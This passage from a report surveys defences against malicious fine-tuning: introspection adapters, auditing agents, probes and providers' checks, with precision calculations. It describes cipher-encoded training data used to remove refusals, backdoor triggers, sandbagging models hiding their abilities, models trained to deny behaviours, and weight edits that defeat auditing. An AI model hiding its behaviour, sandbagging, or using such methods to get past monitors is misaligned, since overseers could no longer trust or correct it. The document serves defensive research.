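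This is a serious problem for a provider, who doesn't know what kind of behaviour a customer may have hidden. Goel and colleagues blamed the small size and narrow range of their training data.

They also trained an adapter to report the secret number instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models. They tentatively suggest that a model can reveal a behaviour by producing some version of it, but to report a trigger it would have to work backwards from the process that recognises the trigger.

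### How an introspection adapter is trained

*Introspection Adapters*, by Keshav Shenoy and colleagues, extends the method to a larger model and a much wider range of behaviours. Most of the experiments use Llama 3.3 70B. Shenoy and colleagues built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories and trained their main adapter on the first six categories in this table.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
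| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any conversation |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times of day |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who stresses safety |
| Harmful behaviour, often among distracting quirks | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
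| Hidden abilities | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

For most categories, they gave a model a system prompt describing the behaviour, kept the replies that showed it, and fine-tuned a copy on those replies. They also removed some easy clues, for example by rewriting replies that stated the rule the model was following and by adding rows in which an unrelated trigger led to a normal reply. Without these changes, the adapter might have learned to detect the obvious traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations, which a customer's model may not have.

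The adapter then learns to answer questions such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. Write θ for the original weights, Δθᵢ for the change that made copy i, and A for the weights that the introspection adapter adds. If xᵢₖ is a question to that copy and yᵢₖ is a correct description of its behaviour, training adjusts only A to minimise

−Σᵢ Σₖ log p(yᵢₖ | xᵢₖ; θ + Δθᵢ + A)

Every term has the same θ and A, and the questions indicate at most what kind of behaviour to look for. The model therefore has to use information in Δθᵢ to describe the behaviour correctly.

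Suppose there are only two copies, one that mentions tidal pools and one that downplays fire risks, and both get the same question. An adapter that ignores Δθᵢ can do no better than assign each description a probability of one half, for an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. One that uses Δθᵢ can bring the loss close to zero. But an adapter can also reach a low loss by memorising its training models, so researchers have to test it on new ones.

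After this stage, the adapter still produces many plausible but wrong reports. Shenoy and colleagues reduce these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They hold back a tenth of the behaviours from the first stage, have the adapter describe those models, and use a language model to score each report from 1 to 10. The better report in a pair must score at least 7, and the worse one must score at least 2 points lower. Other pairs use the true description as the better report and a description of another model as the worse one.

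For a better report y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the standard DPO loss is

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

where p₀ is a report's probability before this stage, p is its probability now, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. If the accurate report becomes twice as likely and the invented one half as likely, the bracket equals log 4. With β = 1, the loss then falls to 0.22.

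### Models trained on encoded data

The test most relevant to a fine-tuning provider used nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained on harmful data written in a different code. The adapter's training had included neither coded text nor models trained to stop refusing.

Shenoy and colleagues collected 100 self-reports from each of nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grouped similar reports and listed the five behaviours most likely to be real, and a language model checked whether any of the five was correct. They repeated both steps five times per model. The true behaviour appeared in 26 of the 45 lists (57.8%), and at least once for seven of the nine models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the share of models whose behaviour is identified at least once runs from about 40% to 97%.

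Individual self-reports were right only 7% to 28% of the time, so the method relies heavily on the summary that combines them. If 7 of 100 reports describe the same real behaviour and the other 93 are all different, the real one is the most common. But if many of the wrong reports agree, the summary may put an invented behaviour first. In one list that counted as a success, the top guess was that the model discouraged people from seeking emergency medical care, which Shenoy and colleagues say the adapter often invents. The correct guess, that the model complied with requests without questioning them, came second.

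The reports described the loss of refusals but never the code. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the name of the code, like a backdoor's trigger, appeared only in the prompts. This explains why the model did not name the code, but the responses were encoded too, so it does not explain why the model never reported that it sometimes writes in code. Part of the reason may be that the adapter was trained on many harmful assistants but no model that wrote in code.

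The omission makes the report harder to check. A provider told that a model obeys harmful requests would test it by sending some. If those requests were in plain text, the model would refuse them, and the provider might dismiss a correct report as made up. The provider would be more likely to confirm the report if it also looked at the training file, recognised the coded text and repeated the test in the code, as Egler and colleagues' auditing agent did.

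### Tests on other hidden behaviours

The adapter also helped on *AuditBench*, whose models have learned to deny their behaviour. An investigating agent with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for activation oracles, the best tool that uses a model's internals. The six-point lead may be smaller in practice, because the current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for text completion with a helper model, on a set that includes retrained models. When Shenoy and colleagues questioned the models directly, 50 of the 56 gave at least one correct report.

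Another test used the open copy of Anthropic's model with 52 biases, all serving the hidden aim of scoring well with a reward model. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. It had not learned one of the 16 directly, but had generalised to it from other biases. This is a good result for an adapter trained to report one behaviour per model. But the model never stated its underlying aim, so an auditor would have had to infer it from a partial list of biases.

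The weakest evidence comes from Cedar and Oak, the two models that hid their abilities in the sandbagging game. Shenoy and colleagues tested them with an adapter whose training had included models with hidden abilities. With this adapter, Cedar and Oak claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models, which do not hide their abilities. However, the details were wrong. A typical report said the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the prompt included a password, which describes the adapter's training examples, not Cedar or Oak.

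Shenoy and colleagues chose this lenient measure because the reports did not match the true behaviour. They warn that Cedar and Oak may share an unrelated feature with the training models. They also warn that the rate of such claims may vary widely among models with no hidden behaviour. They did not test the game's harmless models, which had misled the human investigators.

### Why the adapter can work

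Larger models benefit more from the adapter. *Introspection Adapters* measures the report rate, the share of answers that correctly state the hidden behaviour. On new behaviours from the training categories, this rate rose from 37.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 77.3% for the largest one tested (14 billion). Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the main reason their adapter generalised better than Goel and colleagues' adapter.

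Variety in the training behaviours also helps. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training on seven categories instead of one raised the report rate on new behaviours of the same kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On *AuditBench*, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. Adding more behaviours within each category helped less. For the 70-billion-parameter model, an adapter trained on 40% of the behaviours did as well on *AuditBench* as one trained on all of them.

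The preference stage improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar behaviours, especially on *AuditBench*. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that it works by making invented reports less likely.

Even very small adapters work well, which suggests that fine-tuned models already contain much of the information needed to report their behaviour. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer of Qwen3-14B achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer made reports 2.38 times as accurate as with no adapter. Because this vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, it cannot contain the answers and can only make a model more likely to use what it has learned.

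Shenoy and colleagues also looked inside a model trained to add safety warnings to every sentence. When the model was asked about itself without an adapter, words related to the warnings appeared in its middle layers but faded before the final ones. With the adapter, they lasted long enough to reach the answer. This example is less informative about backdoors, because the model may have been about to add a warning to its answer, as it was trained to do with every sentence.

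*who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a small independent study from 2026, suggests that the adapter may work partly by changing the character the model plays. Adding a vector associated with the role of a spy matched the adapter's detection rate on some of the models Shenoy and colleagues released. But one of the answers the study presents as a success is a vague description of friendly conversation that happens to mention coming "full circle", so a lenient grader may explain part of the result. The study did not test the spy vector on *AuditBench*.

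The same study found that when researchers supplied a misleading start to the answer, the model with the adapter almost always continued with a false report. The model did this without the adapter too, so the adapter probably did not cause the problem. A provider should still let the model begin its own answer.

### Invented behaviours

The adapter's main weakness is that it reports behaviours the model does not have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original model, many of the reports described behaviours from the adapter's training set. This is expected, because every model in that set had an implanted behaviour, so the adapter was never trained on a case with nothing to report. If it cannot tell what a model has learned, its best guess is a description that was often correct in training.

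Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B to use as controls, so none of their main results has a false-alarm rate. This matters most for the models trained on encoded data. The adapter learned to describe a hundred harmful roles, so five guesses about a harmless model might also include unquestioning obedience, but nobody knows how often this would happen. They note in their summary that the report rate measures only true positives.

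In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the released adapter for Qwen3-14B on seven models with hidden behaviours and one harmless control. They asked each model 100 questions, took five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one answer was right. This measure is generous, because if each answer is independently right 8.5% of the time, 36% of questions will count as hits.

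| What the model learned | Questions with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| To add French phrases after a French cue | 100% |
| To format some replies as computer terminal sessions | 100% |
| To give harmful advice when a prompt has a marine theme | 37% |
| To bring up German nationalism and history | 33% |
| To give false answers | 8% |
| To phrase some replies as requests for cooperation | Almost 0% |
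| To reply entirely in French after a trigger | 0% |
| Control: to give thorough answers | 36% |

The adapter found one French behaviour every time and never found the other. Its two perfect scores may partly reflect memorisation. Kutsyk and Zieliński's reconstruction suggests that both datasets were in its training set, though they could not confirm this.

Across all eight models, 59% of answers described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have. For the two hidden behaviours that the adapter almost always missed, the figure was at least 99%. A provider therefore cannot assume that confident, repeated reports are more likely to be true. Most of the harmless model's wrong answers also described invented quirks. It described its real tendency towards thoroughness on 36% of questions with the adapter, compared with 55% without it.

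The settings used to fine-tune a model can affect how accurately it reports its behaviour as much as the behaviour itself does. When Kutsyk and Zieliński trained the model that adds French phrases with a larger and stronger adapter, the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 100% to 10%. For other behaviours, the share changed less or rose. A provider has an advantage because it runs the fine-tuning and can therefore train its introspection adapter on models made with the same settings as its customers' models.

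One remedy for false reports is to include harmless models in the training set and teach the adapter to say that it has found nothing, but this might also make it miss real problems. In one set of experiments, adding the models with harmless roles cut the average report rate on harmful *AuditBench* models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to predict harm. They did not measure whether false reports also fell, so the extra examples may still have been worthwhile.

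A provider could also check each of the five guesses with a yes-or-no question. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions as well as open ones, and it judged whether a given description applied to a model with more than 90% accuracy. That accuracy would need testing on harmless models and unfamiliar kinds of behaviour, where the open reports are least reliable.

A model's internals might also help separate true reports from invented ones. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair were trained to make the same decisions, but one was built to report its preferences faithfully and the other unfaithfully. In the faithful models, decisions and reports seemed to rely on similar parts of the network. In the unfaithful ones, the parts that mattered most were at layer 49 for decisions and layer 38 for reports. These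 preferences were openly expressed, however. To make the same comparison for a hidden behaviour, a provider would first need a prompt that triggers it.

### Ordinary fine-tuned models

An introspection adapter might also reveal accidental losses of safety. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested this with 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face. They measured how each model's replies to 1,523 harmful requests differed from those of the original model, then trained adapters to report whether the fine-tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category of harm. Unlike the adapters of Shenoy and colleagues, these were trained on many examples in which the correct answer was that little had changed.

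The table shows accuracy on fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B that were not in the training set. In the last column, the category of harm was new too.

| Method | New models | New models and categories |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% |
| Probe on activations | 66.4% | 45.0% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% |
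| Modified introspection adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% |

The standard adapter did far better than simply asking the model, but on new categories it did slightly worse than giving the same answer every time. The modified version did better because it receives the output of the customer's adapter separately from that of the original weights, so it can work directly on what fine-tuning changed. Each layer of the standard introspection adapter instead works from the same input as the customer's adapter. On Gemma 3 12B, however, the modified version was right 51.9% of the time on new models and categories, while always giving the most common answer was right 51.0% of the time.

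A provider could instead send the same 1,523 requests to each customer's model and measure the change directly. That would be slower but more reliable for harm that appears in reply to plain requests. An adapter is more useful if it can report problems that such requests do not reveal, but this experiment did not test that. Unlike a probe, an adapter can also describe a change in words. Yoshida and colleagues found that models with adapters wrote much better reports than models without them.

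### Cost and later methods

An introspection adapter takes much more work to build than to use. The provider has to fine-tune hundreds of models, write descriptions of their behaviour and train the adapter in two stages. It can then add the adapter to any customer's model and ask the model questions. But the adapter works only with the original model it was built for, so a provider that offers several models needs one for each and another for every new release.

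The adapter is also worse at reporting traits that the original model already had. In one experiment, it reported two *AuditBench* behaviours at rates of 22% and 26% when they came from later fine-tuning, but 8% and 10% when the original model had them throughout the adapter's training. Shenoy and colleagues were surprised that the adapter reported such traits at all, since it had ample opportunity to learn to treat them as normal.

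Google DeepMind researchers found a way to get more from the same set of training models. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, retrained the adapter on 520 of the released Qwen3-14B models and found that it soon memorised them. After 300 training steps, it had seen each one about 18 times, and more training slightly reduced its accuracy on *AuditBench*. They therefore created extra examples by averaging the weights of two models:

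θ_mixed = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Models fine-tuned from the same original can usually be combined in this way, and the result tends to show some of both behaviours. The adapter learns to describe the mixture, and the provider does not have to fine-tune anything new.

Mixing raised the average report rate on *AuditBench* by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to 20%. The largest gain, 7.3 points, was on the transcript-trained models with KTO, which most resemble a customer's. The gain on the document-trained models with KTO was 0.36 points. Mixing cannot create a kind of behaviour that is missing from the training set. Boëlle and colleagues did not measure how often the adapter makes harmless models report behaviours they don't have.

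Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each customer's model, using the customer's data. They average the model's activations on prompts from the training file and subtract the average on ordinary prompts, which gives a direction that should represent what the model learned. They then train the adapter to keep the activations close to that direction while the model answers questions about itself. Another term in the loss keeps the model describing the behaviour in clear English, because the model may otherwise act out the behaviour, for example by answering in French.

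This adapter gave at least one correct answer to 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. It invented 29% of its answers, while the introspection adapter invented 59%. This difference in invented answers shrank when people checked the labels, but did not disappear. The adapter's reports also depended on what the model had learned, not only on the file. Partway through fine-tuning, before the model had acquired its French habit, the adapter gave a correct answer to at most 8% of questions, compared with more than half once the model had the habit.

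A provider has the training file this method needs. However, the adapter's training examples start the model's answer with an admission that it does something unusual, so this adapter, too, was not trained to report that a model has no unusual behaviour. The method estimates the direction from at most 500 rows, and a few harmful rows in a large file might hardly affect the average. Kutsyk and Zieliński did not test the method on encoded data.

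*LoRAcles*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, trains many adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trains a language model to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about the documents. This avoids the need to invent behaviours and label them by hand. The paper reports the best results so far on *AuditBench* and says the method can detect the subtle changes left by subliminal learning. If so, it could help a provider detect behaviours that reading the training file would not reveal.

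Their developers have mostly tested these methods on models not designed to resist them. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (2026) shows that someone who can edit a model's weights directly can defeat an introspection adapter, though a customer who supplies only training data does not have that access.

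## What the error rates mean for a working service

The checks that fine-tuning providers document are much simpler than an auditing agent or an introspection adapter, and mostly look for openly harmful content. A provider that adds a stronger method has to decide how to respond to its alarms, and the right response depends on how many of them are false.

### What providers check and whom they admit

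Microsoft checks both the data and the model, according to its undated guide *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which Egler and colleagues cite as from July 2025. Before training, it scans the file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and scores the replies in the same categories. Customers cannot deploy a model that produces harmful content too often. Microsoft does not charge for jobs that fail either check, and customers cannot change the thresholds.

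OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, an undated guide with a notice from 2026, describes a similar test of the finished model in 13 categories. If too many replies in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI also screens the training file. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, an undated post on its developer forum, quotes an error message that attributes the rejection to "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies.

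Neither guide describes a safety check during training. OpenAI saves a working copy of the model after each pass over the data and lets the customer use the last three, so an audit would have to cover those copies too. In reinforcement fine-tuning, Microsoft tests the model at regular intervals, but these tests use the customer's validation data and measure progress on the task.

Microsoft and OpenAI also monitor models in use. Microsoft filters prompts and replies by default. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* page, the company may block users for suspicious activity involving biology or chemistry, and an organisation can lose all access after repeated violations. The Microsoft and OpenAI pages describing these measures are undated.

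Thinking Machines Lab leaves more to the customer. Its Tinker service lets developers write their own training scripts for open models, and opened to everyone on December 12, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last updated on July 15, lists forbidden uses and makes customers responsible for following the rules. The policy describes no checks on data or models, but Tinker has separate service terms, so the company may still run checks.

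The evidence for Google and Anthropic is older. In January 2024, Stanford's HAI institute listed both among companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. In September 2024, Anthropic made its smallest Claude 3 model, Haiku, available for fine-tuning through Amazon Bedrock. This evidence doesn't show what either company checks or allows now.

Where the rules are known, access to fine-tuning for the strongest models is limited. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. It barred organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's guide lists only April 2025 versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning.

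On May 30, 2026, Microsoft announced a restricted release of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5. Its undated guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, lists GPT-5 as invitation-only but mentions no such restriction for the older o4-mini.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and runs the auditing agent once on each. At a 56.2% detection rate, the agent catches about 6 of the malicious jobs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. If m is the malicious share of jobs, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

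precision = mD / (mD + (1 − m)F)

which here is about 5%. An alarm makes a job about 53 times as likely to be malicious as before, but roughly 19 out of 20 flagged customers are still innocent.

The figure of 10 malicious jobs is invented, and precision depends heavily on it. Precision also depends on the false-alarm rate, as this table shows for a detection rate of 56.2%.

| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
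|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5.6 | 99.9 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 56.2 | 99.0 | 36.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.6 | 10.0 | 36.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 56.2 | 9.9 | 85.0% |

A provider cannot achieve the results in the last two rows just by raising the agent's threshold. In the experiment, removing the single false alarm cut detection to 6.2%. If a stricter threshold gave a 0.1% false-alarm rate with 6.2% detection, the provider would probably catch at most one of the 10 malicious jobs, and precision would be 5.8%, hardly better than before.

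The true false-alarm rate could also be well above 1%. Assuming the audits were independent, its confidence interval extends up to 5.4%. At that rate, there would be about 540 false alarms and precision would fall to 1%.

If 10 jobs are malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.056% for half of all alarms to be correct. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 5,300 different harmless jobs with no false alarms, and training them at $120 each would cost about $640,000. A large provider could instead run the agent on customers' past jobs, but it could not be certain that all of them were harmless.

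The detection rate could be lower in practice, because a real attacker can choose the attack that works best and try again. If each attempt independently has a 43.8% chance of getting past the agent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of three attempts does. Closing the account after the first confirmed attack would prevent further attempts, unless the attacker can easily open another account.

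Egler and colleagues accept that attackers could still often evade their agent and conclude that both error rates must fall before a provider can rely on it.

### Why the headline figures cannot be ranked

The best-known results for three of the methods are 56.2%, 57.8% and, for the probe, over 99%. Each figure measures something different, so the gap doesn't show that the probe is far better than the other two.

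| Method | Result | What counts as a success | Test on harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | 56.2% | An audit of a harmful model gives a score of at least 9 | 1 of 100 audits scored that high |
| Introspection adapter | 57.8% | A list of five guesses includes the true behaviour | None for this result |
| Probe | Over 99% | The probe classifies one request correctly | 99.6% to 100% accuracy |

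Only the agent's figure measures decisions about whole fine-tuning jobs at a stated false-alarm rate. It also covers several kinds of attack, while the adapter and probe results come from models trained on encoded data.

The 57.8% in *Introspection Adapters* comes from nine models, all of them malicious. A provider using the adapter as a detector might flag every model whose five guesses include something harmful. If half of all harmless models also received such a guess, a flag would raise the chance that a job was malicious from 0.1% to only about 0.12%. If just 1% did, the adapter would be about as useful as the agent. Nobody has measured how often harmless models receive such a guess.

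*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports the probe's figure for single requests, but a customer may send thousands. Suppose the probe has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless request, independently of the others. A harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests then has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, so the provider cannot close an account over a single flag. That customer has only about a 0.4% chance of five or more false flags, while a malicious customer who sends 20 encoded requests would almost certainly be flagged at least five times.

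A fixed limit of five flags would still fail for busier customers. A customer who sends 10,000 harmless requests would have a 97% chance of reaching it, so the limit has to rise with traffic. False flags are also unlikely to be independent, because a customer with unusual data will send many similar requests. For example, a probe that is 99.9% accurate overall could repeatedly flag the same protein laboratory.

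### Combining two detectors

Two detectors can do better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose that a second detector catches 50% of malicious jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and that its errors are independent of the agent's. If the provider acts when either of them raises an alarm, it catches

1 − (1 − 0.562)(1 − 0.5) = 78.1%

of malicious jobs, but the false-alarm rate almost doubles, to 1.99%. If it acts only when both raise an alarm, detection falls to 28.1% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. With 10 malicious jobs in 10,000, that gives about three true alarms and one false one.

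Independence matters a great deal here. If F is the false-alarm rate of each detector and ρ is the correlation between their false alarms, the chance that both flag the same harmless job is

F² + ρF(1 − F)

The table shows what this means when F is 1%. It assumes that the detectors still catch malicious jobs independently.

| Correlation ρ | Harmless jobs that both flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|
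| 0 | 1 | 73.8% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.3% |

With a correlation of 0.5, an alarm from both detectors is no stronger evidence of an attack than an alarm from the agent alone, and the provider catches half as many attacks.

Different detectors' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. Kashmiri text or protein data may look odd to any reader of the file. A well-intentioned job that has made the model less safe should set off every accurate detector. Two auditors built on the same language model may miss the same things, including a trait hidden in numbers that look meaningless.

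Detectors that use different evidence are more promising to combine. Egler and colleagues expect attackers to put misleading material in the training file to distract the auditor, although their own attempts to do so failed. A probe that uses only the fine-tuned model's activations would not take that material as input. But an attacker may prepare for both methods. The main experiments also used different models and attacks, so their results cannot be used to work out how often the methods fail on the same job. A provider could measure this by running all the detectors on one large set of harmful and harmless fine-tuned models.

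### Using a cheap screen before an expensive audit

A provider can save money by giving the most thorough audit only to jobs that a cheaper method flags, but whether it needs to depends on the thorough audit's price. The $1 audit, in which the agent only reads rows and queries the models, detects 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The version that detects 56.2% costs more, though Egler and colleagues do not report how much.

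At $1 each, auditing all 10,000 jobs would cost $10,000. Training them would cost $1.2 million at the experiment's cost per job, so the provider could easily afford to audit every one. A screen is more useful for the version that combines ten audits, which would cost about $10 per job, or $100,000 in total, plus the cost of the eleventh agent.

Suppose a cheap screen passes 80% of malicious jobs and 5% of harmless ones to the ten-audit version, which would then examine about 508 jobs at a cost of about $5,100. The ten-audit version detects 50.7% of malicious jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the two stages make independent errors, it would catch four of the eight malicious jobs that reach it and wrongly flag about five harmless ones. Using it on every job would catch five malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones. With the screen, the provider would therefore catch one fewer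 malicious job but avoid most of the expense and nearly all the false alarms.

The 80% is optimistic, because at a 5% false-alarm rate the best single agent in the experiment detected 60.1% of harmful jobs with every tool, and the agent that only read rows detected 43.1%. Moderation would be a worse screen, because it flags none of the rows in most of the attacks. Later audits cover only the jobs that the screen flags, so a provider should also audit some unflagged jobs at random to estimate how many attacks it is missing.

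A probe could also trigger an audit after release. If it flags several of a customer's requests, the provider can give those requests to the auditing agent, which then has real examples of the code or trigger, so it no longer has to guess how to elicit the behaviour. However, the customer may already have received harmful answers by then.

### Refused customers and missed attacks

If the provider in the first example refuses every flagged job, it turns away about 18 honest customers for each malicious one it stops. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 18 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That is plausible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but less clear for a weaker model, since an attacker could download an open model of similar ability and fine-tune it privately.

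The provider can reduce the harm to honest customers by investigating flagged jobs before refusing them. If a person spent two hours on each of the 106 flagged jobs, at $100 an hour, the review would cost about $21,000, or $3,800 for each malicious job the agent catches. A precision of 5% is therefore poor grounds for automatic refusal but may be good enough for choosing which jobs a person should examine. The reviewer will make mistakes too, especially when the training file is unreadable.

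Existing checks refuse jobs from some customers who appear to be honest. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a job that Microsoft's data check refused because of violent content. The customer needed those examples to build a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to change the filters on models in use, but this did not affect the check on training data.

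A refusal can also be hard to understand. The customer whose file OpenAI rejected had first run every row through the company's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another undated post on the same forum, a customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's safety test although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had fixed the problem, so the test may have been at fault. These individual complaints don't show how often wrongful refusals occur.

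Some inconsistency is likely even when a test works as intended. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints to see whether safety scores are repeatable, given the randomness in models' replies and in training. A model close to a threshold may pass one day and fail the next. Having many thresholds makes this worse. If a harmless model had an independent 1% chance of failing each of OpenAI's 13 categories, it would fail at least one 12% of the time.

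An honest customer needs to know why a job failed to correct the data or appeal, but the same explanation helps an attacker learn what the provider can detect. Naming a broad category, as Microsoft and OpenAI do, reveals little. An auditing agent's full report would reveal much more because it describes the evidence and the tests that exposed the behaviour.

### What an audit does to privacy

Microsoft runs its safety evaluations in private workspaces and does not store training data for them. It keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. An auditing agent would be more intrusive, because it reads individual rows and quotes suspicious ones in full in its summaries. If the provider deletes these summaries, it cannot show a customer why it refused a job or check whether several accounts have uploaded similar files. If it keeps them, it has to protect another copy of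 what may be medical or commercial secrets.

The company that hosts a model may not be the one that made it. For some models on its platform, Microsoft does not share customers' prompts and replies with the model's maker, and the models themselves store neither. The maker then cannot monitor that traffic for misuse and has to rely on the host. Probes could help, because they can run while the model answers and save only a score. But a provider will usually need the request as well to investigate an alarm.

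A provider can compare weights or use an introspection adapter without anyone reading the customer's rows, which is an advantage when the data is sensitive. The results can still reveal private information, because a model that accurately describes what it has learned may describe a customer's confidential product.

### Restricting access to vetted customers

A provider can also reduce the risk by letting fewer people fine-tune its strongest models. Suppose vetting keeps out 9 of the 10 malicious customers and admits all the honest ones. The number of malicious jobs then falls from 10 to 1 without a detector, while the agent alone would leave about 4. Vetting this accurate would be more effective than the best published audit, but nobody has measured how well providers can recognise malicious customers in advance.

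Vetting also makes each alarm less informative. With 1 malicious job left among almost 10,000, the agent's precision falls to about 0.6%. This matters less if the provider admits only a few hundred customers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 500 jobs would produce about five false alarms, and a person could investigate each one thoroughly. The provider could also afford the ten-audit version for every job, at about $5,000 excluding the cost of the eleventh agent.

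Vetting customers does little to stop poisoned or accidentally harmful data, since a trustworthy customer can upload either without knowing it. An attacker can also take over a vetted customer's account. The provider still needs to audit the models, but in these cases the customer can help by explaining what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

The current restrictions may have little to do with security. Microsoft tells customers who want to fine-tune GPT-5 to contact their account team, but its guide lists no criteria for access. Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI cited the abilities of its newest models when it emailed developers about closing its platform. OpenAI based its first two cut-offs on whether a customer had used the service before, which is a poor way to judge whether that customer is honest.

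Restrictions burden honest users too, since a small company or a university may have no account team to vouch for it. The restrictions also make the detectors harder to study. Egler and colleagues trained all 13 of their models through OpenAI's service, and after January 6, 2027, outside researchers will no longer be able to repeat that experiment there with a larger number of harmless jobs.
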